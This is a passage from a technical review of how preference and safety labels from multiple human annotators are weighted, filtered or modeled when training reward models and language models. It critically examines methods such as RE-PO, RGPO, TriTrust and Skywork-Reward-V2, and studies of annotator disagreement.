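Once the votes are in, expert review can focus on the contested answers. If a specialist relabels ten of the 200, the two careful annotators will be right on all ten. If we start with no knowledge of which camp is usually right, the probability that they are right on the next contested answer is then 11/12, or 92%. Twenty gold questions chosen at random gave 75%, because the camps disagreed on only four of them.

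The specialist should also check some unanimous items, because if all five annotators used the outdated list, there would be no disputes to reveal the error.

A trusted sample does not always lead to a better voting rule. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* used 100 trusted labels per dataset to choose among a plain majority, a 75% threshold and two rules that account for shared errors. On fresh preference pairs, choosing this way gained only 0.12 percentage points over always using one rule, a difference that could easily be chance. On each of eight factual datasets, the method chose the plain majority.

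Repeated items are cheaper because they need no expert. The developer shows annotators something they judged earlier and checks whether their answer is the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants preferred the same answer on 68% of repeated comparisons. If a person picks their usual favorite with probability p each time, two choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)², so a 68% match rate corresponds to a p of 80%. A single label from these participants would therefore differ from their usual preference about one time in five. With only 75 comparisons, the true match rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%.

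Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats in all and at least 20 other items before each repeat. At $0.50 per label, repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Twenty repeats give a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which is precise enough to identify someone who clicks at random but not to rank competent annotators.

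Repeats cannot show that a lone dissenter is correct, since all five annotators in the example would pass every one.

### Asking annotators to predict the vote

People who know that a popular belief is wrong often also know that it is popular. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use this to find correct minority answers without an answer key. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

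The standard example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people say yes. In a version given by *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021), 60% answer yes and expect 90% of people to agree with them. The other 40% answer no, but they expect 60% to say yes because they know the mistake is common. The average prediction for yes is

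0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%

Only 60% answered "yes", fewer than predicted. "No" received 40% of the votes, more than the predicted 22%, so the method selects it.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 50 questions about state capitals, 80 trivia questions, 80 skin lesions that dermatologists diagnosed from images, and prices of artworks, according to Scientific American's *Hive Mind*. Across all topics, it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting and 22% to 24% fewer than two methods that use people's confidence, MIT reports. If majority voting were wrong on 20% of questions, a 21.3% reduction would lower the error rate to about 16%. The reduction was larger on state capitals, at 48% according to The Next Web. Those questions suit the method especially well because people who know the real capital can easily guess why others choose the bigger city.

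The five medical annotators show what happens without that awareness. Suppose the three who follow the outdated list expect everyone to agree with them. If the other two know that the list is still widely used, they might predict that 60% will follow it. The average prediction for the wrong label is then 84%, above its actual share of 60%, so the method correctly selects the label chosen by the other two. If those two have never heard of the list, they will also expect everyone to agree with them. The average prediction for the wrong label is then exactly 60%, equal to its actual share, and the method cannot choose between the labels.

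The method suits pairwise preferences in one respect, because they offer only two options. With three or more possible answers, it can pick the wrong one even under ideal conditions, as a counterexample in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) shows. But preference datasets typically have only a few annotators per item, so one odd prediction can change the result. The method also requires a second question for every item. None of Prelec and colleagues' experiments involved comparing answers from a language model.

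### Do inconsistent annotators bias harm labels?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether annotators have stable preferences before combining their labels. They examined PluriHarms and PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers. Annotators often contradicted themselves in both datasets. The median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on 56% of pairs of similar items in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

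Some of the score differences in PluriHarms are reasonable, because the two requests differed in harmfulness in four of the seven prompt pairs. On the three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 29% of the paired scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

They then asked whether inconsistency affects the final labels, and found that the less consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13.19 points lower on average than the more consistent half. They conclude that inconsistency makes harm labels more permissive and does not average out. They report that removing the less consistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts.

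The 13-point gap is between the two halves, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about half as much. The flips come from simulated votes in which five annotators at a time decided whether each prompt scored above 50. The majority label changed on 17 prompts when the five came from the more consistent half instead of from everyone, and on 11 when they came from the less consistent half. Seventeen of 150 prompts is 11%, but the reported 18.6% is close to the sum of the two counts, which would not measure the effect of removal alone.

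The dataset also makes label flips likely, because Li and colleagues chose borderline cases, with 64% of the prompts written to fall near the middle of the harm scale. Drawing five people from a random half of the annotators would flip some of these labels too, but the simulation doesn't include that comparison.

The link between inconsistency and leniency may be partly a product of how Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency. For this analysis they did not count contradictions on similar prompts. They grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

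variance of an annotator's ratings within a theme / variance expected for random sets of that annotator's ratings

A high ratio counts as inconsistency. Dividing by each person's own variance is meant to correct for differences in how people use the scale, but it does not remove the effect of the scale's upper limit. Suppose a lenient annotator rates five prompts in one theme 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and five others 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. The ratio is 0.27. A strict annotator sees the same differences but adds 30 points to every rating, up to the maximum of 100. The ratings in the theme become 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100, and the ratio drops to 0.04. The strict annotator looks far more consistent only because ratings cannot exceed 100. Ceiling effects could therefore produce some of the observed link, though the published results do not show how much.

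The measure can also penalize careful reading. An annotator who gives 95 to every prompt that mentions self-harm, including one from a person who wants to avoid the risks, has a ratio near zero, while an annotator who distinguishes between those prompts has a higher ratio. A better test would be whether annotators who contradict themselves on equivalent prompts also give lower harm ratings.

Even if the link is real, PluriHarms has no answer key to show whether the stricter or the more lenient ratings are closer to correct. Removing the less consistent annotators might remove errors, or mainly remove people with a higher threshold for harm. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they leave open whether filtering would improve one.

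## Training reward models and language models on filtered or weighted labels

The annotator models described so far compare people who labeled the same items, but many preference datasets have only one label per pair. Recent methods use the predictions of the model being trained in place of other annotators' labels. The model has learned from thousands of other labels, so its prediction for a pair roughly estimates what other annotators would have chosen.

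### How the model weights a label

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each pair has a correct preference, which an annotator reports with probability η and otherwise reverses. Crowd-BT makes the same assumption but needs many comparisons of the same items, whereas a language model can score answers that nobody else has judged.

Suppose an annotator chose answer A, and the model gives a probability p that A is better. This label can arise in two ways:

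- A is better and the annotator reported it correctly, with probability ηp.
- B is better and the annotator reversed the preference, with probability (1 − η)(1 − p).

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the label is correct is

w = ηp / (ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p))

Equivalently, the odds that the label is correct are η/(1 − η) times p/(1 − p), so the model's prediction counts like the vote of one more annotator. If p is 0.2, the model's odds are 1 to 4. An annotator with η = 0.9 contributes odds of 9 to 1, so the combined odds are 9 to 4 and the label has a weight of 0.69. If the annotator has η = 0.6 instead, they contribute odds of 1.5 to 1 and the same label has a weight of 0.27.

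Training alternates between two steps, as in other EM algorithms. The E-step calculates w for every label. The M-step trains the model on the penalty

−[w log p + (1 − w) log(1 − p)]

and sets each annotator's η to the average weight of that person's labels. A label for A with a weight of 0.69 therefore counts as 69% of a vote for A and 31% of a vote for B. To save computation, Cao and colleagues update η after each small batch of labels, moving it a tenth of the way toward the batch average.

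The table shows how strongly one label pulls the score difference toward the annotator's choice. The pull is 1 − p in ordinary training and w − p with the weights.

| Model's probability for the label (p) | Ordinary pull | Weight at η = 0.9 | Pull at η = 0.9 | Weight at η = 0.6 | Pull at η = 0.6 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
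| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

In ordinary training, the labels to which the model assigns the lowest probability have the most influence on its updates. This is useful if those labels are right and harmful if they are misclicks. Weighting reduces their influence, especially when they come from unreliable annotators.

Cao and colleagues write that a weight near zero reverses the direction of training, but the formula does not support this for annotators who are better than chance. When η is above 0.5, w is larger than p, so the label still pulls toward the annotator's choice, even if weakly. The pull reverses only if η falls below 0.5.

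### How the model can confirm its own mistakes

Suppose a pharmacist labels 100 pairs correctly, 30 of them about drug interactions. The model was trained mostly on labels from laypeople who miss those interactions, so it gives the pharmacist's label a probability of 0.2 on the 30 pairs and 0.9 on the other 70. If the developer repeats the reliability update until it converges, the pharmacist's estimated reliability η is 0.90, and each of the 30 labels has a weight of 0.68.

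Suppose that further training on the laypeople's labels lowers the model's probability for those 30 labels to 0.05. The pharmacist's η drops to 0.70 and the weight of the 30 labels to 0.11. The model assigns high probability to all the laypeople's labels, so their η rises toward 1 and their wrong labels get almost full weight. This is the problem of shared errors again, except that the model has now learned the annotators' mistake, and its probabilities help determine who is rated reliable.

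Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliability converges to the true one from any starting value between 0 and 1. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities already match the true preferences, which is the goal of training. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to wrong labels, but report no sign of this in their experiments.

The model's starting point matters a great deal, as Hosseini and colleagues showed in simulations of TriTrust, their method for learning a reward model together with a trust value for each annotator (β in the scaled form of Bradley–Terry). They ran each mix of four annotators 200 times and counted how often the learned scores pointed in the right direction.

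| Simulated annotators | Model starts with all scores equal | Model starts with large random score differences |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 inverting | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 inverting | 0% | 62.5% |

When all scores start equal, every annotator has the same influence on the first update, so the majority sets the direction. When scores start with large random differences, the method at first gives more weight to annotators who happen to agree with those scores. Small initial differences did little harm, and the method still found the right direction in at least 92% of runs with a reliable majority.

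Many language-model experiments use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores an answer by how much more likely the model has become to write it since training began:

score = b × log(current probability / starting probability)

where b is a constant. All scores are therefore zero at the start, p is 0.5 for every pair, and each label's weight equals its annotator's η. Training methods that leave the starting probability out of the score lack this neutral start. SimPO, for example, scores an answer by its average log probability per token under the current model. If the model already tends to write confident prose, SimPO's first weights will favor labels that prefer it.

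### RE-PO with virtual and real annotators

Cao and colleagues added their weights to DPO, SimPO and two related methods, IPO and CPO. They trained two language models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on preference data. The data did not identify annotators, so they treated all labels as coming from one virtual annotator. They compared the results with ordinary training and with label smoothing, which lowers confidence in every label by the same amount.

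The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. Length control corrects for the judge's tendency to favor longer answers.

| Training method | Mistral, ordinary | Mistral, smoothing | Mistral, RE-PO | Llama, ordinary | Llama, smoothing | Llama, RE-PO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DPO | 28.5 | 29.7 | 35.5 | 40.8 | 41.3 | 44.1 |
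| IPO | 30.8 | 29.7 | 32.9 | 43.6 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| SimPO | 28.3 | 26.5 | 30.4 | 44.5 | 48.1 | 46.9 |
| CPO | 26.3 | 28.5 | 27.6 | 35.9 | 35.3 | 40.1 |

RE-PO beat ordinary training in all eight cases, by 1.3 to 7.0 points, and beat label smoothing in six. But these runs used one virtual annotator, so every label had the same η, and the weights differed only because the model assigned some labels lower probability than others. The results therefore support giving less weight to improbable labels, but they provide no evidence about modeling individual annotators.

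The largest gain also depended on the initial value of η. With DPO on Mistral, an initial η of 0.9 gave a win rate of 35.5%, which was 7.0 points above ordinary DPO. Values of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 gave 30.9% to 31.4%, a gain of 2.4 to 2.9 points. Cao and colleagues used the best setting in their main results and measured it on the same benchmark, so the 7-point gain is probably somewhat optimistic.

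The test with real annotators used MultiPref and gave each of its 227 annotators a separate η. The win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama, and the gains were similar with a different AI judge. However, the test compares only ordinary DPO with the full method. A version that treats all 227 people as one annotator might have done as well, since the virtual annotator produced DPO gains of 7.0 and 3.3 points on the other data. Neither set of experiments included a consensus filter.

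On MultiPref, most annotators had an estimated reliability close to 1, but some had much lower estimates, whether the initial η was 0.80 or 0.99. Cao and colleagues describe the annotators with low estimates as noisy, but they had no answer key to check this. The pharmacist in the earlier example would also get a low estimate.

The reliability estimates were checked in a simulation, with GPT-4o's labels as the reference. The simulation used two copies of a preference dataset, one per simulated annotator, and added increasing amounts of artificial noise to one copy. The estimated reliability of both annotators stayed close to the reference values. This is good evidence that the method can detect noise, but artificial noise is easier to detect than a mistake that the model has also learned.

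Individual cases suggest that the weights can help identify real labeling errors. One prompt in the data without annotator records asked for the topic of a text as a single number and nothing else. Both answers gave the right number, but the preferred one added a long series of unrelated problems and solutions, while the rejected one added a single line of explanation. RE-PO estimated only a 3.7% probability that the recorded preference was correct.

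### Weighting pairs by agreement among reliable annotators

Huang and colleagues use overlapping labels instead of the model in training. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO, ICML 2026), first fits Dawid–Skene to the annotators' labels, then trains on the most probable label for each pair, dropping pairs it infers to be ties.

RGPO then gives each remaining pair a training weight. It ignores annotators who marked a tie and calculates what share of the remaining annotators' total reliability supports each answer. If these shares are P and 1 − P, agreement is

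s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The training weight is

½ [tanh(s/λ) + 1]

where λ controls how quickly the weight rises with agreement. At λ = 1, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split pair 0.50.

In effect, RGPO combines an annotator model with a soft consensus filter, and the filter partly undoes the benefit of recovering an outvoted label. Suppose a pharmacist with a reliability of 0.8 prefers the ibuprofen warning, and two laypeople, each with a reliability of 0.5, prefer the cheerful yes. If annotators' errors are spread evenly over the wrong labels and all three labels are equally common, Dawid–Skene chooses the pharmacist's label. But the pharmacist has only 44% of the total reliability, so agreement is about 0.01 and the weight is 0.50. In training, that label gets 57% of the weight of a unanimous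 one, which is close to the minimum.

It also discards more pairs than an unweighted vote because it produces more ties. The share of ties rose from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. That left 7,424 MultiPref pairs for training, instead of 9,177 under the vote. Huang and colleagues see the extra ties as ambiguous pairs on which a vote would have forced a decision. But one side may have been right on some of them, and dropping those pairs loses the correct labels.

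The tests used real annotators, identified in HelpSteer2 only by their position in the label list. Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with DPO, SimPO and IPO on each dataset and compared RGPO with an unweighted vote. RGPO had a higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in all 12 comparisons, eight of which were statistically significant. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, RGPO did better in ten of 12 comparisons, significantly so in four.

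The gains varied widely. The largest was an increase from 28.6% to 40.3% with SimPO and Llama on HelpSteer2, where training on the voted labels had made the model worse. With IPO on the same model and data, the gain was only 0.06 points.

Further tests with DPO and Llama on MultiPref help explain the improvement. The confidence filter in the table removed the pairs that annotators said they were least confident about.

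| Training data | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unweighted vote | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Confidence filter | 36.1 | 45.2 |
| RGPO without Dawid–Skene | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| RGPO without agreement weights | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Full RGPO | 38.3 | 46.6 |

Dawid–Skene accounts for most of the gain, since agreement weights alone did about as well as a vote. But using the Dawid–Skene labels also meant removing many contested pairs, and this table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the labels and how much from the removal. An agreement threshold that removed as many pairs would have been a useful comparison. On Arena-Hard, the simple confidence filter did almost as well as Dawid–Skene labels without the agreement weights.

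A majority vote is a form of consensus filtering, so this study compares the two approaches on real data. It does not test a filter that requires agreement on each pair. Both benchmarks rely on AI judges, so a higher win rate could mean that training recovered correct labels or that it moved the model toward a style that the judges score highly.

### Reversing annotators in robot control

Hosseini and colleagues work on simulated robot control, where the true reward is known, so they can measure success without a judge. All their annotators are also simulated. Each annotator labels a separate set of pairs, so no vote or agreement threshold is possible, and consensus filtering is not among the baselines. The baselines are PEBBLE, which weights all labels equally, and RIME and MCP, which try to limit the damage from individual wrong labels.

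With three reliable annotators and one who always inverted the preference, TriTrust reached about 85% success on a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole. Training on the true reward reached 100%. RIME succeeded about half as often as TriTrust, and the other two methods almost never did. On a running task, TriTrust earned a reward of about 800, and the best alternative earned 570. The differences between methods were much smaller when the fourth annotator chose at random instead of inverting.

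An inverting annotator can be more useful than a random one. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, two reliable annotators and three random ones produced a reward of 263. Replacing one random annotator with an inverting one raised the reward to 533, because TriTrust could reverse that annotator's choices. The advantage disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

Hosseini and colleagues also tried the label-flip formula that RE-PO uses, with the same reward network. On the walking task with two reliable annotators, two random ones and one who inverted the labels, the reward with this formula leveled off at about 850 and later dropped to about 700, while TriTrust held at about 950. The comparison favors TriTrust because the simulated annotators followed its formula.

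These results provide little evidence about ordinary preference data, where consistent inverters are probably rare. TriTrust gave annotators who inverted only some of the time a trust value near zero or slightly positive, so their labels mostly didn't count. It also uses a single trust value for each annotator across all topics.

### Reliability based on what an annotator could know

A developer can also base reliability on what an annotator was able to judge. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, proposes modifying the Bradley–Terry model to reflect how well an annotator's choice is likely to match their true preferences. Knowledge gaps, limited resources and cognitive biases can weaken the match. Hosseini and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan that similarly estimates the reliability of each judgment and uses it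 to weight reward-model training.

In the scaled form of Bradley–Terry, β can be set for each judgment instead of each person. For example, a developer who knows that laypeople cannot check drug interactions without a reference could set β to 0.1 for their labels on such pairs and to 1 for a pharmacist's. If three laypeople prefer the cheerful yes and the pharmacist prefers the other answer, the laypeople have a combined weight of 0.3, so the pharmacist's label prevails. On a pair about the tone of a birthday message, all four could have a β of 1.

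Because these values do not come from agreement, the laypeople cannot look competent just by sharing a mistake. But the developer has to know which judgments are beyond which annotators, and a wrong guess would discount annotators who were right. The workshop paper tested its approach where annotators were likely to be unreliable, and found that the resulting preference models gave more weight to factuality than models from existing methods did. The abstract does not give the size of the effect, specify whether the annotators were real, or list a consensus filter among those methods.

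Outside information can also come from a validation set. *DORM* (2025) weights each preference pair by the model's uncertainty and by disagreement among predictions, then adjusts the weights to improve performance on validation data. A 12-billion-parameter reward model trained this way on 50,000 examples scored 90.5% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two answers. *Keep the Best, Forget the REST* filters out the pairs that are hardest and most ambiguous for the model during DPO. If laypeople's labels made a drug-interaction pair hard for the model, this filter could remove the pharmacist's correct label.

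### Filtering with trusted reward models

The best results for filtering come from *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. Its filter checks whether a label agrees with trained models rather than whether annotators agree with each other, so its success is not direct evidence for consensus filtering.

The team began with about a million pairs and worked through them in eight rounds. People verified some of the labels under a strict protocol, using search engines to check factual claims and language models to help with code. Language models labeled more pairs, guided by similar examples that people had verified. The team trained one reward model on the language models' labels and a separate "gold" reward model on only the human-verified labels.

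These models then filtered tens of millions more pairs without additional human work. A label passed if it agreed with the gold model and with either the other reward model or a group of AI judges. The team also tried reversing rejected labels instead of discarding them.

To check the filter, people judged random samples of kept and reversed pairs. The table shows how often they agreed with the resulting label.

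| Models used as the filter | Kept labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two older reward models | 71% | 60% |
| Best reward model from the eight rounds | 78% | 79% |
| Gold reward model | 84% | 88% |
| Both newer models | 86% | 92% |

Agreement between models was not enough on its own, since the two older models together did no better than the better one alone, which scored 72% and 61%. Most of the improvement came from training on verified labels, which work much like gold questions. Even the best filter kept some labels that people rejected, about 14 in every 100, and about 8 of every 100 reversals replaced a label that people considered right.

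An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the 26 million pairs that passed filtering averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks. The best earlier open reward model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. Adding rejected pairs with their labels reversed raised the new model's average to 88.6, so the rejected pairs contained useful information.

The benefit extended to language models. The team used reinforcement learning to train a version of Llama-3.1-8B, once with each reward model, and averaged its scores on four conversation benchmarks. The average was 40.9 with the new 8-billion-parameter reward model and 34.4 with the best older one.

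The team also compared ways of preparing the data after the same eight rounds, using an early version of the dataset.

| Data preparation | Average reward-model score |
|---|---:|
| No filtering | 72.2 |
| Filtering by models, without human-verified examples | 74.2 |
| Filtering with human guidance | 79.0 |
| Filtering with human guidance, plus reversed labels | 83.0 |

Human guidance helped more when people had better information. In a separate test, the starting reward model scored 71.0. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised this to 71.4. Adding notes on what a good answer should contain raised it to 72.1, and the full protocol with outside tools raised it to 74.2. For the ibuprofen question, a search engine could help a layperson find an interaction they would otherwise have missed, which no weighting formula can do when every annotator is wrong.

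These results strongly support a filter built on carefully verified labels. The team did not test an annotator model, so the results do not show that the filter beats one. They also do not show how the filter treats correct labels that were outvoted, because it does not use the votes. If the verifiers and both models share a systematic error, the filter will remove or reverse the labels that could have exposed it.

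### The missing comparison

None of these studies uses an independent answer key to compare an annotator model with an agreement threshold on the same real multi-annotator preference data.

| Study | Annotators | Consensus filter as baseline | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | One virtual; 227 real in MultiPref | None | Win rates from AI judges |
| Huang and colleagues | Real, but not identified in HelpSteer2 | Majority vote, no agreement threshold | Win rates from AI judges |
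| Hosseini and colleagues | Simulated | None | True reward in control tasks |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | Real verifiers, plus language models | None; filters by agreement with models | Reward-model benchmarks and human checks |

Huang and colleagues come closest. With DPO on MultiPref and Llama-3-8B, their method, RGPO, gained 2.8 points, and Cao and colleagues' RE-PO gained 4.4. The methods can't be ranked by these gains because the two teams prepared the data and trained the models differently, and even their ordinary DPO models scored differently. The tests that did use expert answer keys, such as those by Singer and colleagues, compared majority voting with annotator models on classification labels and did not train a language model on the results.

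A team could use MultiPref to test the two methods directly by training the same model once on data filtered by an agreement threshold and once on data from an annotator model. Both runs should use the same number of pairs, so that neither method benefits from having more data. Specialists would need to create the answer key by checking a sample of the pairs on which annotators split. With 400 such pairs, the standard error of each method's accuracy would be at most 2.5 percentage points. The sample would have to contain questions that evidence can settle, because even MultiPref's experts often disagreed.

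## Judgments with no single correct answer

No evidence can settle whether a mild joke about the founder of a religion is offensive. Yet Dawid–Skene gives every item one true label, and the many-facet Rasch model gives every item one position on a scale. If two groups of annotators label an item differently because they hold different values, these models can only represent the disagreement as a trait of the annotators, such as low competence or unusual severity.

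### One truth for two groups

Suppose five annotators label 1,000 jokes as offensive or acceptable. All five call 200 of the jokes offensive and 600 acceptable. The other 200 mock religious figures. The two religious annotators call these offensive, and the three secular annotators call them acceptable. Nobody has misread a joke, and everybody would give the same labels again.

A majority vote records the 200 religious jokes as acceptable. The religious annotators lose every one of these votes 3–2.

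Dawid–Skene produces the same labels with far more confidence. If it starts from the majority labels, it estimates that the religious annotators wrongly flag 200 of 800 acceptable jokes, a false-alarm rate of 25%, and that the secular annotators make no mistakes. With all accuracies capped at 99%, its estimated odds that a religious joke is acceptable are about 250,000 to 1.

The religious annotators' labels then count for less on other subjects too. Suppose one religious and one secular annotator judge a joke about disability, and only one of them calls it offensive. The model gives a 25% probability that the joke is offensive if the secular annotator flagged it, but only 1% if the religious annotator did.

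A severity model does not treat the minority as mistaken. Suppose the fitted severities are −1.5 for the religious annotators, who apply the label readily, and 1 for the secular ones. A joke that two of the five call offensive then has a position of about −0.51. An annotator of average severity would call it offensive 37% of the time, so "acceptable" is still the more likely label.

This model also assumes that an annotator is equally strict on every topic. Suppose the five also judge 200 jokes that mock atheists, and only the secular annotators object. Each annotator has now called 400 of 1,200 jokes offensive, so the severity model estimates the same severity for all five, and its labels match the majority vote. Dawid–Skene estimates that the religious annotators miss half of all offensive jokes, in addition to their false alarms.

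If three of the annotators were religious and two were secular, all three methods would reverse their labels on the contested jokes, so those labels depend on whom the developer happened to recruit.

The votes on the original 1,000 jokes have the same pattern as the medical labels in the earlier example, where three annotators formed a mistaken majority because they relied on an outdated list. Nobody has made a mistake about the jokes, but a developer can't distinguish the two cases from the votes alone.

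### Contested pairs in preference data

Zhang and colleagues read samples of contested pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and recorded the likely causes of each disagreement. A disagreement could have several causes, and the table shows the most common ones.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Length of the answers | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
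| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. They inferred the causes of disagreement from the answer pairs and agreed only moderately with one another, with a kappa of just under 0.6. Even if the figures are rough, much of the disagreement concerns matters such as length, on which neither side has to be wrong. But if one answer contains an error, an annotator who noticed it may have been right and outvoted.

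Zhang and colleagues then tested how reward models score contested pairs. One model, trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores, gave the two answers an average gap of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a preference and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. On contested pairs the gap was 1.22, or 1.34 when annotators on both sides felt strongly. Zhang and colleagues describe this as treating contested pairs like those with an agreed preference. That description is slightly too strong, since the gap for contested pairs is about halfway between the gaps for agreed preferences and agreed ties.

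Bradley–Terry models were slightly worse than chance at detecting strongly contested pairs from a small score gap, whether trained on majority labels or all labels. A small gap can mean either that few annotators care or that both sides feel strongly.

Zhang and colleagues' alternative predicts a mean and a spread for each answer's score. Under their rules, a score difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, and one above 1.5 counts as a strong preference. If the difference has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, 90% of annotators will call the pair a tie. If the standard deviation is 3, 13% will call it a tie, 31% will strongly prefer the first answer, and another 31% will strongly prefer the second.

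On MultiPref, this model predicted annotators' preferences about as well as Bradley–Terry. Given one strongly contested pair and one other pair, it picked out the contested one 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for Bradley–Terry. A developer who used it to find contested pairs would still make many mistakes.

AI judges have a similar weakness. A judge using the prompt from Arena-Hard, one of the benchmarks used to test RGPO, declared a winner about as often on contested MultiPref pairs (73.8%) as on pairs with an agreed preference (73.1%). When annotators disagreed about whether the model should comply or refuse, the judge favored the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Higher win rates on such a benchmark may therefore partly reflect the judge's preferences on contested pairs.

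### The boundary between hateful and offensive

Muhumuza and colleagues examined where annotators of HateXplain disagree. Each post had three annotators. On 405 (42.6%) of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, they split 2–1 between hate speech and offensive speech, and none labeled the post normal.

The team trained three classifiers. One learned from majority labels and another from soft labels, which record each label's share of the vote. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged those outputs to make a prediction.

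| Classifier | Accuracy on agreed posts | Accuracy on boundary posts | Average confidence when wrong on boundary posts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 59.5% | 71.0% |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 60.5% | 64.8% |
| One output per annotator | 82.6% | 55.3% | 49.5% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that better training cannot solve the problem and that developers have to change how they collect labels, for example by replacing the two categories with a graduated scale of harm. This conclusion depends on how they measured accuracy. They do not say which labels they treated as correct, but they sort disputed posts by a single label, which appears to be the majority's. If so, a classifier that agrees with the outvoted annotator is always marked wrong, even when that annotator is right.

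Such a test also limits how high a classifier can score. Suppose 60% of all potential annotators would call a certain post hateful and 40% would call it offensive. When three of them split 2–1, the majority label is "hateful" 60% of the time. Even a classifier that estimated the division of opinion exactly would therefore score only 60% on such posts, about the same as the first two classifiers. Those two classifiers' scores could mean that they failed, or that they did nearly as well as any classifier could.

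Averaging the third classifier's outputs also recombines the annotators' views and, as Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge, can hide a minority view that individual outputs had learned to predict. A fairer test would compare each output with new labels from the same annotator. The drop in confidence is still a benefit, because a classifier should be unsure about posts that people disagree about.

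### Telling different values from mistakes

Developers can learn more by asking annotators to review their labels later. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a dataset in which four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained each answer. Two months later, the same annotators reviewed all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

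In the simplest models, a typical annotator disagreed with the consensus label about 18% of the time but later rejected their own label only about 7% of the time. The odds of disagreeing with the consensus were nine times as high on ambiguous items, yet annotators were somewhat less likely to reject their own labels on those items. The ninefold difference is partly circular, because Chew and colleagues used the annotations themselves to identify ambiguous items. Still, annotators often stood by labels that a consensus filter would have removed.

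Chew and colleagues also propose a test for whether a task has one truth or several. Annotators review one another's labels, and the test measures how much acceptance depends on the item, the labeler, the reviewer, and the pairing of labeler and reviewer. If some items confuse everybody, it is reasonable to model the task as having a single truth and some hard items. If certain pairs of annotators consistently accept each other's labels, there may be several truths. Ordinary preference datasets don't record the reviews this test needs. The test also can't rule out a shared mistake, because annotators who trust the same outdated drug list would accept each other's labels too.

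In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) infer annotators' reasons from their labels alone. Their method lists the concepts present in each text, such as a mention of a weapon, and finds simple rules that predict when a given annotator will call the text unsafe. For five AI annotators on one safety dataset, these rules correctly predicted 71% to 83% of labels.

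The team then applied the method to DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people each labeled. The annotators were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply. Comparing their rules with rules fitted to safety experts' labels revealed different kinds of disagreement:

- Some annotators flagged conversations in which the user had said something harmful, even if the reply was safe. They had misunderstood the task.
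- Others flagged replies that changed the subject instead of objecting to a harmful claim. The instructions did not make clear whether changing the subject was good enough.

Measuring competence against the experts' labels would give both groups lower scores. But the first group needs clearer instructions, while the second has exposed a policy question that the developer has to answer.

Oesterling and colleagues also found differences between demographic groups. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot responded kindly before changing the subject. Millennial annotators tended to call this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. Most groups had rules that covered some conversations they considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. These group findings are tentative. With only 350 conversations and many possible rules,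 some differences could be due to chance. The team also fitted each group's rules to that group's majority vote, which hides disagreement within the group. They do not claim that demographic identity causes the differences.

### More than one acceptable answer

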